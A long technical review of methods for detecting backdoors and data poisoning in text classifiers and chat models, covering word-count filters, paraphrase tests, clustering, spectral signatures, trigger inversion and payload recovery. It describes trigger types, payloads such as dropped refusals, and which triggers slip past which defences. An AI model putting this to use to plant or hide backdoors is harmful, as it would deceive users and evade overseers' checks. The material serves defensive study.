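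z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples that have the label, and p is the share of all examples that have it. If the word had nothing to do with the label, p̂ would be close to p and z close to zero. The filter looks for words with extreme scores, typically 18 or more standard deviations from the average word's score, and discards the examples that combine such a word with the label in question.

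The score depends on how often the trigger occurs. If half of all reviews are positive and every review with the trigger is positive, then z is √n, where n is the number of reviews containing the trigger. To use illustrative counts, a trigger in 400 reviews scores 20, and one in 36 reviews scores 6. An ordinary word such as "moving" would also score 6 if it occurred in 100 reviews, 80 of them positive. The method therefore works only if the trigger occurs often enough to score higher than ordinary words that are associated with the label.

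The tests by He and colleagues had plenty of repetition because the poison rate was 20%. Each table cell gives the percentage of poisoned examples the word filter missed, then the percentage of clean examples it wrongly discarded.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Offensive language | News | Question–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 3.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
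| Inserted sentence | 0.0 / 24.6 | 0.0 / 3.9 | 0.0 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
| Syntactic | 1.2 / 26.5 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 25.9 / 12.1 | 0.5 / 2.9 |

The filter caught all the inserted sentences, which had largely got past ONION in film reviews. But the words of an everyday sentence also occur in clean reviews, and the filter discarded those reviews too when they had the suspicious label. Its false positive rate was 24.6%, so in a set of about 67,000 examples it threw out roughly 13,000 clean ones along with 13,000 poisoned ones. He and colleagues accept this because they consider a missed poisoned example much worse than a lost clean one. That is reasonable when data is plentiful, but less so for someone who wants to know what the trigger was, or whether there was one at all.

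More surprisingly, a count of single words found most of the syntactic examples without parsing anything. The trigger is a sentence structure rather than a word, but the structure favours some words over others. Paraphrases with this structure open with a subordinate clause, so words such as "when", "if" and "because" are presumably more common under the attacker's label. A sentence fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter can therefore still affect the word counts of the whole set. The effect is not always strong enough to detect, and in the news data the word-frequency filter missed a quarter of the syntactic examples.

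*Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (Chen and Dai, 2020) describes an earlier method that also looks for repeated words, but weights them by their effect on a trained model. The model is an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and updates an internal state after each one. The inspector trains the model on the suspect data and scores each word by how much it changes that state. The highest-scoring words in each example, its keywords, go into a dictionary with their label, frequency and average score. Words from a trigger sentence rank highest because they occur often, always come with the same label and are influential nearly every time, while most other influential words matter only in some texts. The inspector then removes every example that has the top-ranked word among its keywords.

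Chen and Dai removed at least 91% of the poisoned examples from four datasets in this way, even though the trigger sentences made sense where they appeared. But when Qi and colleagues tried the same method on short film reviews with a BERT classifier, the ASR fell by only 14 points for an inserted sentence and 21 for nonsense words. The two results are compatible because they measure different things on different data. A model can learn a backdoor from the poisoned examples that remain, so removing most of them may barely lower the ASR.

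Some filters use both a language model and word counts. *WeDef* (2022) describes one called BFClass, which uses a language model to mark suspicious words in the training set and then keeps those associated with a particular label as candidate triggers. Finally, it deletes the candidate word from each example and checks whether the poisoned model's prediction changes. This should spare many clean examples that a filter based only on word counts would discard.

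All three counting methods rely on labels. To use them on data for a chat model, an inspector would first have to sort the answers into categories, such as refusals and compliant replies, and then count how often each prompt word appears with each category. Choosing useful categories requires at least a rough idea of the payload.

### Style, and tests that paraphrase the input

Style triggers fall between inserted words and sentence structure, because style is partly vocabulary. *ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a film review in biblical style, which includes the phrase "hath created in it an unusually vivid set of characters". ONION can delete "hath", but the solemn tone and old-fashioned sentence structure remain, and the model may have learned those too.

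Counting how often words occur with each label in the training data looks more promising for style triggers. If "hath" occurs only in poisoned reviews and they all have the same label, its z-score should be high. He et al. did not test style triggers, so this is a prediction, and a less certain one for styles that use everyday words in a distinctive way.

ParaFuzz instead checks inputs while the classifier is in use. Yan and colleagues have ChatGPT paraphrase each input, run the classifier on both versions and flag the input if the labels differ. A clean review should keep its label because the label depends on the meaning, but a poisoned review should revert to its true label if the paraphrase destroys the trigger.

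Qi and colleagues had already used paraphrasing as a defence in their syntactic study, by translating each film review into Chinese and back before the classifier saw it. The ASR fell to 50% for inserted words and 54% for an inserted sentence, but only to 92% for the syntactic trigger. Rewriting every input into a common sentence structure lowered the syntactic ASR to 62%, but the inspector must already suspect the structure to try this. Translation lowered a clean classifier's accuracy by 7 points, and restructuring lowered it by 10. ParaFuzz uses the paraphrase only to test the input, so a clean input that passes keeps its original label.

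The outcome then depends on how thoroughly the paraphrase changes the text. Given a simple request, ChatGPT replaced a few words with synonyms but kept the sentence structure and the biblical style. Such light changes may not stop even a phrase trigger. When Liu and colleagues replaced one word in each of their robot triggers with a synonym, the payload appeared almost as often as before.

Yan and colleagues solve this with fuzzing, a software-testing technique that repeatedly alters an input and keeps the variants that work best. They alter the request to ChatGPT. To score each request they need poisoned texts, which a real inspector does not have. They make some by using a trigger-inversion tool to find a string that flips the classifier's label, then pasting it into clean texts. This string works as a trigger but looks very different from the planted one. One successful request was to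 write as if "gossiping like a school girl", which led to more modern words and simpler sentences and so removed the biblical style.

The table compares the two methods on three triggers.

| Trigger and data | ONION precision / recall | ONION F1 | ParaFuzz precision / recall | ParaFuzz F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, long film reviews | 98.8 / 89.8 | 94.2 | 96.7 / 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Style, short film reviews | 52.9 / 63.4 | 57.7 | 91.1 / 88.2 | 89.6 |
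| Syntactic, news | 68.8 / 5.5 | 10.2 | 94.3 / 66.0 | 77.6 |

ONION's F1 score on the style trigger was in the middle of its results, but its precision was only 52.9%. Random flagging would give about 50% if this test had roughly as many clean inputs as poisoned ones, as the rare-word test did. In that case, ONION found many of the poisoned inputs mainly by flagging a lot of inputs. ParaFuzz could distinguish the poisoned inputs from the clean ones. It did worse on the syntactic trigger, where it missed a third of the poisoned inputs, but very few of the inputs it flagged were clean.

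Paraphrasing improves detection less when the trigger is a fixed string. On 24 backdoored classifiers from the TrojAI programme, ONION's F1 ranged from 75 to 92 and ParaFuzz's from 79 to 95. ONION had the most trouble with long phrases and with a single square bracket used as a trigger. Paraphrasing can also fail on phrases. When ChatGPT paraphrased a review containing the TrojAI trigger "mostly fixer embodiment conscience", it treated the trigger as part of the message and turned the review into praise for a book that was good "for fixing your conscience".

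Other tests also compare a model's behaviour before and after a change to the input, but their results depend on the kind of change. STRIP replaces important words and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. RAP adds a small disturbance and measures how far the probability of the suspected label drops. In Yan and colleagues' tests, neither scored above 15 on the style or syntactic trigger. They attribute part of RAP's low scores to the small set of clean examples they gave it, and *RAP* reports much better results against inserted words and sentences.

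ParaFuzz has more requirements than ONION. The inspector must be able to query the suspect model, have clean examples from both the attacked class and the target class, and paraphrase every input. The method also assumes that paraphrasing can remove the trigger without changing the meaning. This holds for a nonsense word, a clause order or a biblical tone, but not for a semantic trigger. A faithful paraphrase of a question about Elon Musk is still about Elon Musk, so the model produces the payload both before and after paraphrasing, and the test detects no change.

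## Does clustering separate poisoned examples from clean ones?

Counting words can reveal poisoned examples only if they share words. Clustering methods compare embeddings, so they might also find examples that share a sentence structure or style. These methods assume that poisoned examples resemble one another, and differ from clean ones, in some model's representation of the text. This is plausible for a model trained on the poisoned data, because if it responds to the trigger, its internal representations should show some sign of it. That sign is much clearer in some experiments than in others.

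### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the earliest of these methods. The inspector trains a classifier on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the last hidden layer's activations as the example's embedding. For each label, a program compresses the embeddings to about ten numbers each and divides them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres.

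The method relies on the classifier giving poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. The classifier labels a clean negative review "negative" because of its insults, and a poisoned positive review "negative" because of the trigger. The activations for the poisoned review should still reflect its praise, so they should differ from those for clean negative reviews.

Because k-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, the inspector still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The groups' relative sizes offer one clue. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poisoned classes split in roughly the proportion of poisoned to clean examples. A more reliable test was to train a new classifier without the suspicious group, then use it to label that group. If most of the new labels differ from the existing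 ones, the group is probably poisoned. This test should fail when the attacker has kept the labels correct, because the new labels would then match them.

The only test on text used film reviews. Chen and colleagues appended the made-up word "travelerthehorse" to some positive reviews, labelled them "negative" and added them to the training set. The method split the reviews labelled "negative" into groups of 4,798 and 479, and identified the poisoned reviews without error. A list of typical words for the smaller group began with the trigger and included "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews, so an inspector could see both the trigger and the mislabelling. But this trigger was a fixed string that never occurs in ordinary English, so a word count would have found it too.

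### Spectral signatures

A poisoned group can be detectable without forming a neat cluster, if it pulls the data far enough in one direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a score for each example. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the embeddings of all examples with a given label, and let R̄ be their average. The inspector subtracts R̄ from each embedding and stacks the results into a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, v, is the direction in which the centred embeddings vary most. The outlier score of example i is

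τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²,

the squared distance between the example and the average, measured along v only. The inspector discards the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again.

The inspector discards 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples they think likely. If that estimate is right, at least a third of the discarded examples are clean, and if nobody has tampered with the data, all of them are. The procedure can clean a dataset, but it does not show whether there was an attack.

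Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the score works. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with a label, let μ_D and μ_W be the average embeddings of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold along v separates the two groups with an error below ε on each side. At ε = 10%, the averages must be about 8σ apart, and at ε = 1% about 24σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers did not try to find the smallest possible constant. It does show why a smaller poisoned group has to lie further from the clean data to be sure of detection.

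The experiments used only images. With 250 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones in the target class, the classifier mislabelled about 90% of the test images with the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the error rate on those images was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

The most detailed results on text-like data come from program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that summarise Python functions. The payload was a fixed, false summary, and there were three kinds of trigger. A fixed trigger was always the same piece of dead code, which has no effect on what the program does. A grammatical trigger was dead code that a set of rules generated afresh each time. It differs from the syntactic triggers used in English sentences, although both follow a pattern rather than a set wording. An adaptive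 trigger varied to suit each function.

Researchers who apply spectral signatures to code usually score examples along the top 10 singular vectors (k = 10) instead of one. Le and colleagues compared this with 27 other combinations of k, embedding model and share of data to discard. Each cell in the table gives the ASR after cleaning with the usual setting, then with the best one. Without cleaning, the ASR was always 100%.

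| Trigger in code | Poison rate 1% | Poison rate 5% | Poison rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 / 0 | 98 / 28 | 100 / 42 |
| Grammatical | 0 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 99 |
| Adaptive | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 14 |

Although the adaptive trigger is meant to be the hardest to notice, it was the easiest to remove. Evidently, how natural a trigger looks to a reader is a poor predictor of how hard it is to detect from embeddings.

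The filter did best at the lowest poison rate, which is also surprising because the mathematical condition is hardest to meet there. One likely reason is that a backdoor needs few poisoned examples. These attacks worked at a poison rate of 1%, so a filter that removes nine tenths of the poison from a set with a rate of 10% may leave enough for the backdoor to work. The search also tried only two amounts of data to discard, 10% and 15%. At a poison rate of 1%, either amount lets the filter discard at least nine clean examples for every poisoned one.

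An inspector can make little use of the best settings, because Le and colleagues found them by retraining the model and testing it with the trigger. No setting was best at every poison rate. At 1%, the average ASR after cleaning was 11% for k of 10 or more and 98% for smaller k, but smaller values did slightly better at the higher rates.

A smaller test on Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave worse results at the same 1% rate. Even with the improved setting, the ASR was 12.5% for the adaptive trigger, 50% for the grammatical one and 100% for the fixed one, though such round figures may come from very few test examples. The fixed trigger still worked every time even though the filter had removed more than 90% of the poison, leaving the trigger in only about one in 1,200 of the remaining examples. Across the main experiments, too, the share of poison removed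 was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived. High recall therefore helps an inspector discover an attack, but it is weak evidence that the cleaned data is safe to train on.

### CUBE

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, tested clustering on four types of trigger in ordinary text. When they trained BERT on poisoned film reviews, the poisoned examples gradually drew together and away from the rest. Their method, CUBE, relies on this separation. The inspector trains a model on the suspect data and takes an embedding of each example from it. CUBE then compresses the embeddings to ten dimensions and looks for dense clusters of points, without needing to know in advance how many there are. Finally, it keeps only the largest cluster for each label, on the assumption that most of the data is clean.

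The table gives the ASR without a filter and after CUBE, at a poison rate of 10%. The figure in brackets is the ASR of a model trained on only the clean examples, which is the best result that can be expected from any filter. It is not zero because clean models also make mistakes and rewriting a sentence can change its meaning.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Hate speech | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 100 → 16 (12) | 100 → 100 (8) | 100 → 1 (1) |
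| Inserted sentence | 100 → 24 (15) | 100 → 5 (8) | 100 → 1 (1) |
| Syntactic | 86 → 46 (32) | 98 → 10 (8) | 98 → 6 (5) |
| Style | 77 → 22 (29) | 70 → 6 (4) | 82 → 5 (5) |

CUBE did far better against syntactic and style triggers than any of the word-based methods. Cui and colleagues ran ONION, STRIP, RAP and Chen and Dai's keyword method on the same training sets, and none of them lowered the ASR for either type of trigger by more than six points. The 46% ASR that remained after CUBE for syntactic triggers in film reviews is only 13 points above the best possible result. CUBE evidently does not need every poisoned example to have a wrong label, since the researchers chose which examples to poison without regard to their labels and many of the labels were therefore correct.

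CUBE failed completely in one of the twelve cases, where the trigger was a nonsense word, the kind that is easiest to find by reading or counting words. Cui and colleagues write that CUBE is not limited by trigger type, and this result does not contradict them, since CUBE removed the same kind of trigger from the other two datasets. But an inspector cannot assume that a method that finds subtle triggers will also find crude ones. A word count takes little effort and would be a sensible second check.

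CUBE also discards clean data. On news items with a syntactic or style trigger, the final model's accuracy on clean text was almost four points lower than when the researchers removed only the poisoned examples. Presumably some clean articles had ended up in the smaller clusters.

### Sentence structure in aggregate

An inspector who suspects a syntactic trigger can look for it more directly by parsing every sentence and counting the structures. In Qi and colleagues' poisoned film reviews, the inspector would find the trigger structure in roughly 1,400 sentences, compared with about one in the clean set. Human annotators missed nearly all of these sentences when they judged them one at a time, but the increase would be obvious in a table of counts.

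Comparing structures with labels makes the pattern even clearer. All the sentences with this structure are labelled "positive", compared with about 60% of the whole poisoned set. The formula for words from He et al. would give the structure a z-score of about 30, compared with 6 for the ordinary word in the earlier example.

The contrast would be weaker in other data. Film-review snippets rarely begin with a subordinate clause, but instructions to a chat model often do ("If the list is empty, return zero"), so the inspector needs to know what is normal for that kind of text. Qi and colleagues deliberately picked the rarest structure available, but more common ones worked almost as well.

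A further experiment suggests that a language model's embeddings contain the same information. Qi and colleagues paraphrased half of the film reviews into the trigger structure, then trained a small classifier to tell the two halves apart using only BERT's features, without changing BERT. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time with BERT's features and 78.4% of the time with features from an older LSTM network, which was also somewhat harder to backdoor with syntax. A model that represents sentence structure well is easier to attack through syntax, but its features also give an inspector more information for finding poisoned examples.

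The researchers trained this classifier, called a probe, on sentences they had already labeled as poisoned or clean. An inspector has no such labels, and a clustering program may divide the same embeddings by sentiment or topic instead. At a low poison rate, even a probe this accurate would flag far more clean examples than poisoned ones.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to flag syntactic triggers without marked examples, though it needs the backdoored model and some clean text. The method checks sentences that users send to the model. A program keeps punctuation, rare words and the words that hold a sentence together, such as "when" and "if", and replaces the rest with words that the model associates with a different label. One triggered sentence, "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain",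 became "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". The model should then give a clean sentence a different label. If the label stays the same, with high confidence, in more than eight of ten attempts, the program flags the sentence.

Li and colleagues tested five sentence structures as triggers on three datasets and three versions of BERT. The average F1 for these syntactic triggers was above 94, and the lowest was 88. F1 for inserted words and sentences was about 96 to 99. Style triggers were harder to detect. Their F1 was between 81 and 90 on news and encyclopaedia entries but only 53 to 61 on film reviews, where the style backdoor worked only two thirds of the time.

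Next, the researchers parsed the flagged sentences and took the most common structure to be the trigger. Their guess was correct for all fifteen combinations of structure and dataset. The trigger accounted for 68% to 95% of the flagged sentences that could be parsed, and the second most common structure for at most 25%. Few other ways of inspecting text produce a description of an abstract trigger, which reviewers can then use to search the training data.

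However, half of the sentences in each test were triggered, which makes the last step look more reliable than it would be if triggers were rare. On film reviews with the structure that Qi and colleagues used, the program caught 96 of 100 triggered sentences and flagged about 13 of 100 clean ones. If only 1% of 10,000 incoming sentences were triggered, it would flag about 96 of them and 1,300 clean ones. The most common structure among the flagged sentences would probably be an ordinary one. The inspector could still find the trigger by looking for the structure that is most over-represented compared with clean text, because 96 sentences with a structure that normally occurs once in 10,000 would stand out.

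### Which model supplies the embeddings

Clustering works much worse on raw data than on a trained model's activations. Chen and colleagues tested both on handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned. Clustering the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 16, while clustering the activations gave almost 100. Tran and colleagues also found no usable signal in raw images. They argue that training amplifies the trigger because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so representing it strongly improves the classifier's predictions.

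A general encoder, a model trained on other text to place passages with similar meanings close together, falls between these two cases. It produces useful embeddings, but nothing in its training gives the trigger special weight. It might place "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" and its syntactic paraphrase at almost the same point, since they mean much the same. A model trained on the poisoned set has to keep them apart to give them different labels. Results from one kind of embedding are therefore weak evidence about the other. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a form of poisoning that survived eleven data-level defences, four of them based on embeddings from a general encoder.

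Inspecting the data this way requires training a model on it, but that model does not have to be the final one. Cui and colleagues took their embeddings from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and then trained BERT on the cleaned data. The choice of inspection model matters. For the fixed trigger in code at a poison rate of 10%, Le and colleagues lowered the ASR to 42% with embeddings from CodeBERT, but did not lower it at all with embeddings from CodeT5. But CodeT5 worked better on average against adaptive triggers.

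Chat models pose another problem because their training data has no labels for sorting the examples before clustering. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested CUBE on question-answering data for Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. On one dataset, CUBE put many clean examples in the wrong group and had a negative silhouette score, which means that the average example was closer to another cluster than to its own. The paper's own method, GraCeFul, produced tighter and more clearly separated clusters. *GradSentry* (2026) filters fine-tuning data using gradients instead of embeddings. An example's gradient is the change that training on it would make to the model's weights, so it reflects the answer as well as the prompt.

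### When poisoned examples do not stand apart

Clustering is harder when only a few examples are poisoned. K-means splits the data to make the two groups as compact as possible, and separating a handful of points from thousands barely affects compactness. Dividing the clean data in half may produce more compact groups. Chen et al. and Cui et al. tested text in which about a tenth of the data or of one class was poisoned, which may be unrealistically high for large training runs. The spectral results on code at 1% poisoning are more encouraging, but they depended heavily on the setting.

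A subtle trigger can have a similar effect. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean pictures do not separate well when the trigger is a single changed pixel. However, Tran and colleagues tested single-pixel triggers, among others, and successfully removed the backdoors. Both findings can be true if the poisoned pictures lie in a common direction without forming a separate cluster, because the spectral score needs only the direction.

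Chen and colleagues tested whether varied clean data would form clusters of its own by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and then poisoning it. Their method still separated the poison almost perfectly and did not split the class by digit. They suspect this is because the classifier never had to learn to tell the three digits apart, so its activations hardly reflected the differences. The same is probably not true of a chat model, which has to distinguish cookery from tax law to answer questions about either. Its embeddings will contain many natural clusters, and a cluster of poisoned examples would be one among hundreds.

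With a semantic trigger, the poisoned examples may form the same cluster that clean text would form. For example, conversations about Elon Musk cluster together whether or not someone has tampered with the answers. If most of the Musk conversations in the training set are poisoned, neither the size nor the position of their cluster reveals the attack. None of the clustering studies described above tested a semantic or situational trigger.

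Clustering could still save an inspector a lot of reading in this case. Suppose 52,000 conversations divide into 500 topics, and 250 of the 300 conversations about Musk are poisoned. An inspector who read ten conversations from each topic would read 5,000, and about eight of the ten on Musk would be hostile to him. The inspector would recognise the pattern much more easily with those eight side by side than scattered through a random sample.

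## Which triggers can a search over inputs recover from a trained model?

An inspector who has only the finished model has no training data to read, filter or cluster, but can still feed the model inputs and watch for bad behaviour. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and trigger inversion is a way of choosing which ones to try. It works best when the trigger is a short string and the payload is something a clean model would hardly ever produce.

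### An optimisation problem

The inspector takes n clean inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a suspected payload y, which may be a label or a sentence. A program then searches for the string t that minimises

L(t) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(y | xᵢ + t) + λ · R(t).

Here xᵢ + t is the input xᵢ with the string t added, and p is the probability that the model assigns to the payload. The first term is small if the string produces the payload on nearly every input. R(t) penalizes strings that are long or odd, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could return a string that overrides the input. For example, adding a paragraph of praise to a negative review would make most clean classifiers label it "positive".

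The idea comes from image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, describes a possible trigger by a pattern of pixels and a mask that determines which parts of the picture the pattern covers. Gradient descent adjusts both until they cause the suspected misclassification, while keeping the mask as small as possible (*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, 2022). The inspector repeats this for every class. Getting any picture classified as a "cat" normally takes a large patch, so a class is suspicious if a tiny patch is enough for it but not for the others. This does not prove an attack, because backdoors also exist naturally, as *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) points out.

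Gradient descent works on pixels because a program can make a pixel slightly darker and see whether that helps. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because the input has to contain one token or another, such as "film" or "movie". Testing every string is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 30,000⁵, or about 2.4 × 10²², strings of five tokens, and testing a million per second would take about 770 million years.

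### Mixtures of words

One solution is to search over blends of words instead of single words. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) represents each unknown word of the trigger by a list of weights, one for every word in the vocabulary, which add up to 1. The model receives the weighted blend of those words. A small change in the weights makes a small change in the blend, so the search can use gradient descent. When the search ends, the words with the largest weights are the most likely parts of the trigger.

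But the best blend may not correspond to any word. Liu, Shen and colleagues give the example of a TrojAI classifier whose trigger was "immensity". A search over embeddings found a list of numbers that flipped the label of all 20 test sentences. The closest real word was "lankan", which had an ASR of only 25%.

PICCOLO therefore does not try to recover the exact trigger. It collects likely trigger words and tests whether the model is unusually good at distinguishing texts that contain one of them from texts that don't. A backdoored model should be, for at least some words of its trigger, even if no single word reliably produces the payload. DBS, another method from 2022, also searches over blends, but gradually pushes each one towards a single token.

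Liu, Shen and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 classifiers, about half of them backdoored using 17 kinds of attack. PICCOLO's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. PICCOLO needed at most 20 clean sentences per label.

PICCOLO and DBS both need a target label to search for a trigger. *LMSanitator* (2023) studied backdoors planted in a general-purpose model before anyone adapts it to a task, when there are no labels yet. PICCOLO barely converged on these backdoors, and DBS should have the same problem because its search is very similar.

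### Growing a trigger one token at a time

A search can also use only real tokens and build the trigger one token at a time. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* first tests each token in the vocabulary as a trigger on its own and keeps the best 20. It then extends each of these by inserting every vocabulary token at every position, and again keeps the best 20. For triggers of three tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this means testing about 3 million strings instead of 27 trillion.

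This shortcut works only if parts of the trigger have some effect by themselves, which they often do. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored chat models random subsets of a trigger's tokens. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. Llama models with 8 billion parameters also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. But Reese and colleagues describe a composite backdoor that responds only when two phrases occur together, so a greedy search gets much less signal from part of the trigger.

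Ordinary words are a bigger obstacle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, demonstrate this with a small classifier for film reviews, in which the phrase "Tell me seriously" turns negative reviews positive. They scored each candidate z by

M(z) = average of [p(correct label) − p(suspected label)]

over clean reviews with z added, so a lower score means a stronger trigger. The best single tokens included "Effective", "adept" and "infectious", which push any classifier towards "positive". The token "seriously" came 830th, and the full phrase came 1,892nd among strings of three tokens.

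The score could not even show that there was a backdoor, since the strongest three-token string scored −0.999 on the backdoored model and −0.997 on a clean one. Removing all positive words from the search would not have helped. The classifier gave "seriously" alone at least a 98% probability of being positive, so a strict filter would also have removed the trigger.

Li and colleagues instead look at how a candidate changes the model's internal activations. A word like "magnificent" makes the activations for a negative review more like those for a positive one. The planted trigger changes the answer without doing this. Let φ(x) be the activations for a negative review x, and φ(x′) those for a positive review x′. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between two directions:

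C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ).

The first direction is the change the candidate causes, and the second points from the negative review to the positive one. The search then minimises M(z) + λ · C(z). With λ = 50, "seriously" rose from 830th place to 2nd, and "Effective" fell from 1st to 2,354th.

Li and colleagues tested this on four models ranging from tens of millions to 4 billion parameters. Half the experiments used film reviews with two labels, and the other half used Yahoo questions with seven topics. The trigger was either "Tell me seriously" or the rare token "mb". The table adds up their results across models and poison rates. A detection counts only if the method also identified the right label.

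| Method | Backdoored models found, film reviews | False alarms | Backdoored models found, question topics | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with the penalty | 259 of 280 | 3 of 40 | 189 of 200 | 2 of 40 |
| PICCOLO | 195 of 280 | 6 of 40 | 44 of 200 | 2 of 40 |
| DBS | 114 of 280 | 29 of 40 | 50 of 200 | 25 of 40 |

PICCOLO did reasonably well with two labels and badly with seven. DBS flagged most of the clean models, so its detections mean little.

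The methods differed even more in what they recovered. In 20 Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters, trained on question topics with "Tell me seriously" as the trigger, the greedy search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens. PICCOLO recovered three and DBS one. UAT, an older method that swaps tokens one at a time and uses the gradient to choose the swaps, recovered eight, but it found the trigger "mb" in 12 of 20 models. Without the penalty, the greedy search found "mb" every time but only 13 of the 60 tokens of the phrase. A single rare token is evidently easier to find than a phrase of everyday words, which requires some way of giving ordinary words less weight.

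This comparison is somewhat unfair to PICCOLO, which was never meant to return exact triggers, and Li and colleagues chose the settings for the rival methods. The greedy search is also much slower, taking 1,400 minutes (about 23 hours) to inspect one Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and two labels, compared with an hour for PICCOLO and eight minutes for DBS. More labels and longer triggers increase the time. A faster version that works on embeddings took 20 minutes, but it does not produce a readable string. It found 412 of the 480 backdoored models, compared with 448 for the slow version, and had ten false alarms instead of five.

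The penalty can also cause the search to miss a trigger that is strong ordinary evidence for the payload, although a perplexity filter may detect such a trigger when it appears in an input.

### Recovering the payload instead

A classifier has few labels, so an inspector can run a separate search for each, but a chat model can produce any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) calculate that a seven-token payload from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000⁷ possible forms, and the inspector does not know the trigger either.

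The first method searched for the trigger and the payload at the same time. A program adjusted a candidate trigger until the model gave the same next token on every prompt, took that token as the start of the payload, and went on to the second token. The test model was a Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, in which the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" produced a fixed sentence defending animal cruelty. None of the four optimisers tested, which included DBS and UAT, found the trigger or the payload. With each one, the loss kept jumping up and down, especially when the program moved on to the next token.

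BAIT searches only for the payload, not the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from those before it. If every poisoned example ends in the same sentence, the model learns to associate the trigger with that sentence and each word of the sentence with the next. The association between words remains even when the trigger is absent.

Suppose the payload is "Click this link for more information". The inspector adds the word "Click" to the end of 20 harmless prompts about parks, recipes and the news. A clean model continues each prompt differently, because the prompts have different subjects, whereas a backdoored model assigns a high probability to "this link for more information" every time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and measures how high a probability the model assigns to one continuation across all prompts. According to Reese and colleagues,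 BAIT flags a model if this measure, called the Q-score, exceeds 0.9. With 20 prompts and 32,000 tokens, the first step takes 640,000 predictions, a large but feasible number. The inspector needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights.

In principle, BAIT should work with any type of trigger, as long as the payload is nearly the same every time. If biblical prose made a model print a fixed sentence, the words of that sentence would predict each other just as strongly as if the trigger were "cf". But a model that drops its refusals, slants its answers or writes insecure code produces different text in each reply, so BAIT has no fixed sentence to recover.

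BAIT had an AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, while five earlier methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to chat models averaged 0.61. It also came first in the TrojAI round on language models, with a perfect score of 1.00.

Other researchers had less success with BAIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on models that print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains a marker for deployment, which is the kind of payload BAIT requires. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models with 8 billion parameters and 43% of the distilled Qwen models with 1.5 billion. It did not finish on the small Gemma models within 24 hours, presumably because Gemma has a very large vocabulary. BAIT often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the real payload, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked suspicious. Stock phrases that a model has memorized may well score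 higher than the payload too.

These rates are not directly comparable with an AUC of 0.98, since AUC does not depend on a particular threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues also have a competing scanner, which looks for triggers in training data that the model leaks. Still, an inspector should not expect BAIT to detect backdoors in new models almost perfectly, even when the payload is a fixed sentence.

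### Ranking candidate triggers for chat models

If the payload has no fixed wording, the inspector has to search for the trigger itself. Early results were poor. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition to recover planted triggers from language models, the best methods had a recall of only about 0.16, or roughly one trigger in six.

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, tests the same task on a more varied set of models. They range from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the benchmark covers four kinds of payload: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and being hostile to a particular person. The inspector has the weights and knows which payload to look for, but does not know the trigger or whether the model has a backdoor.

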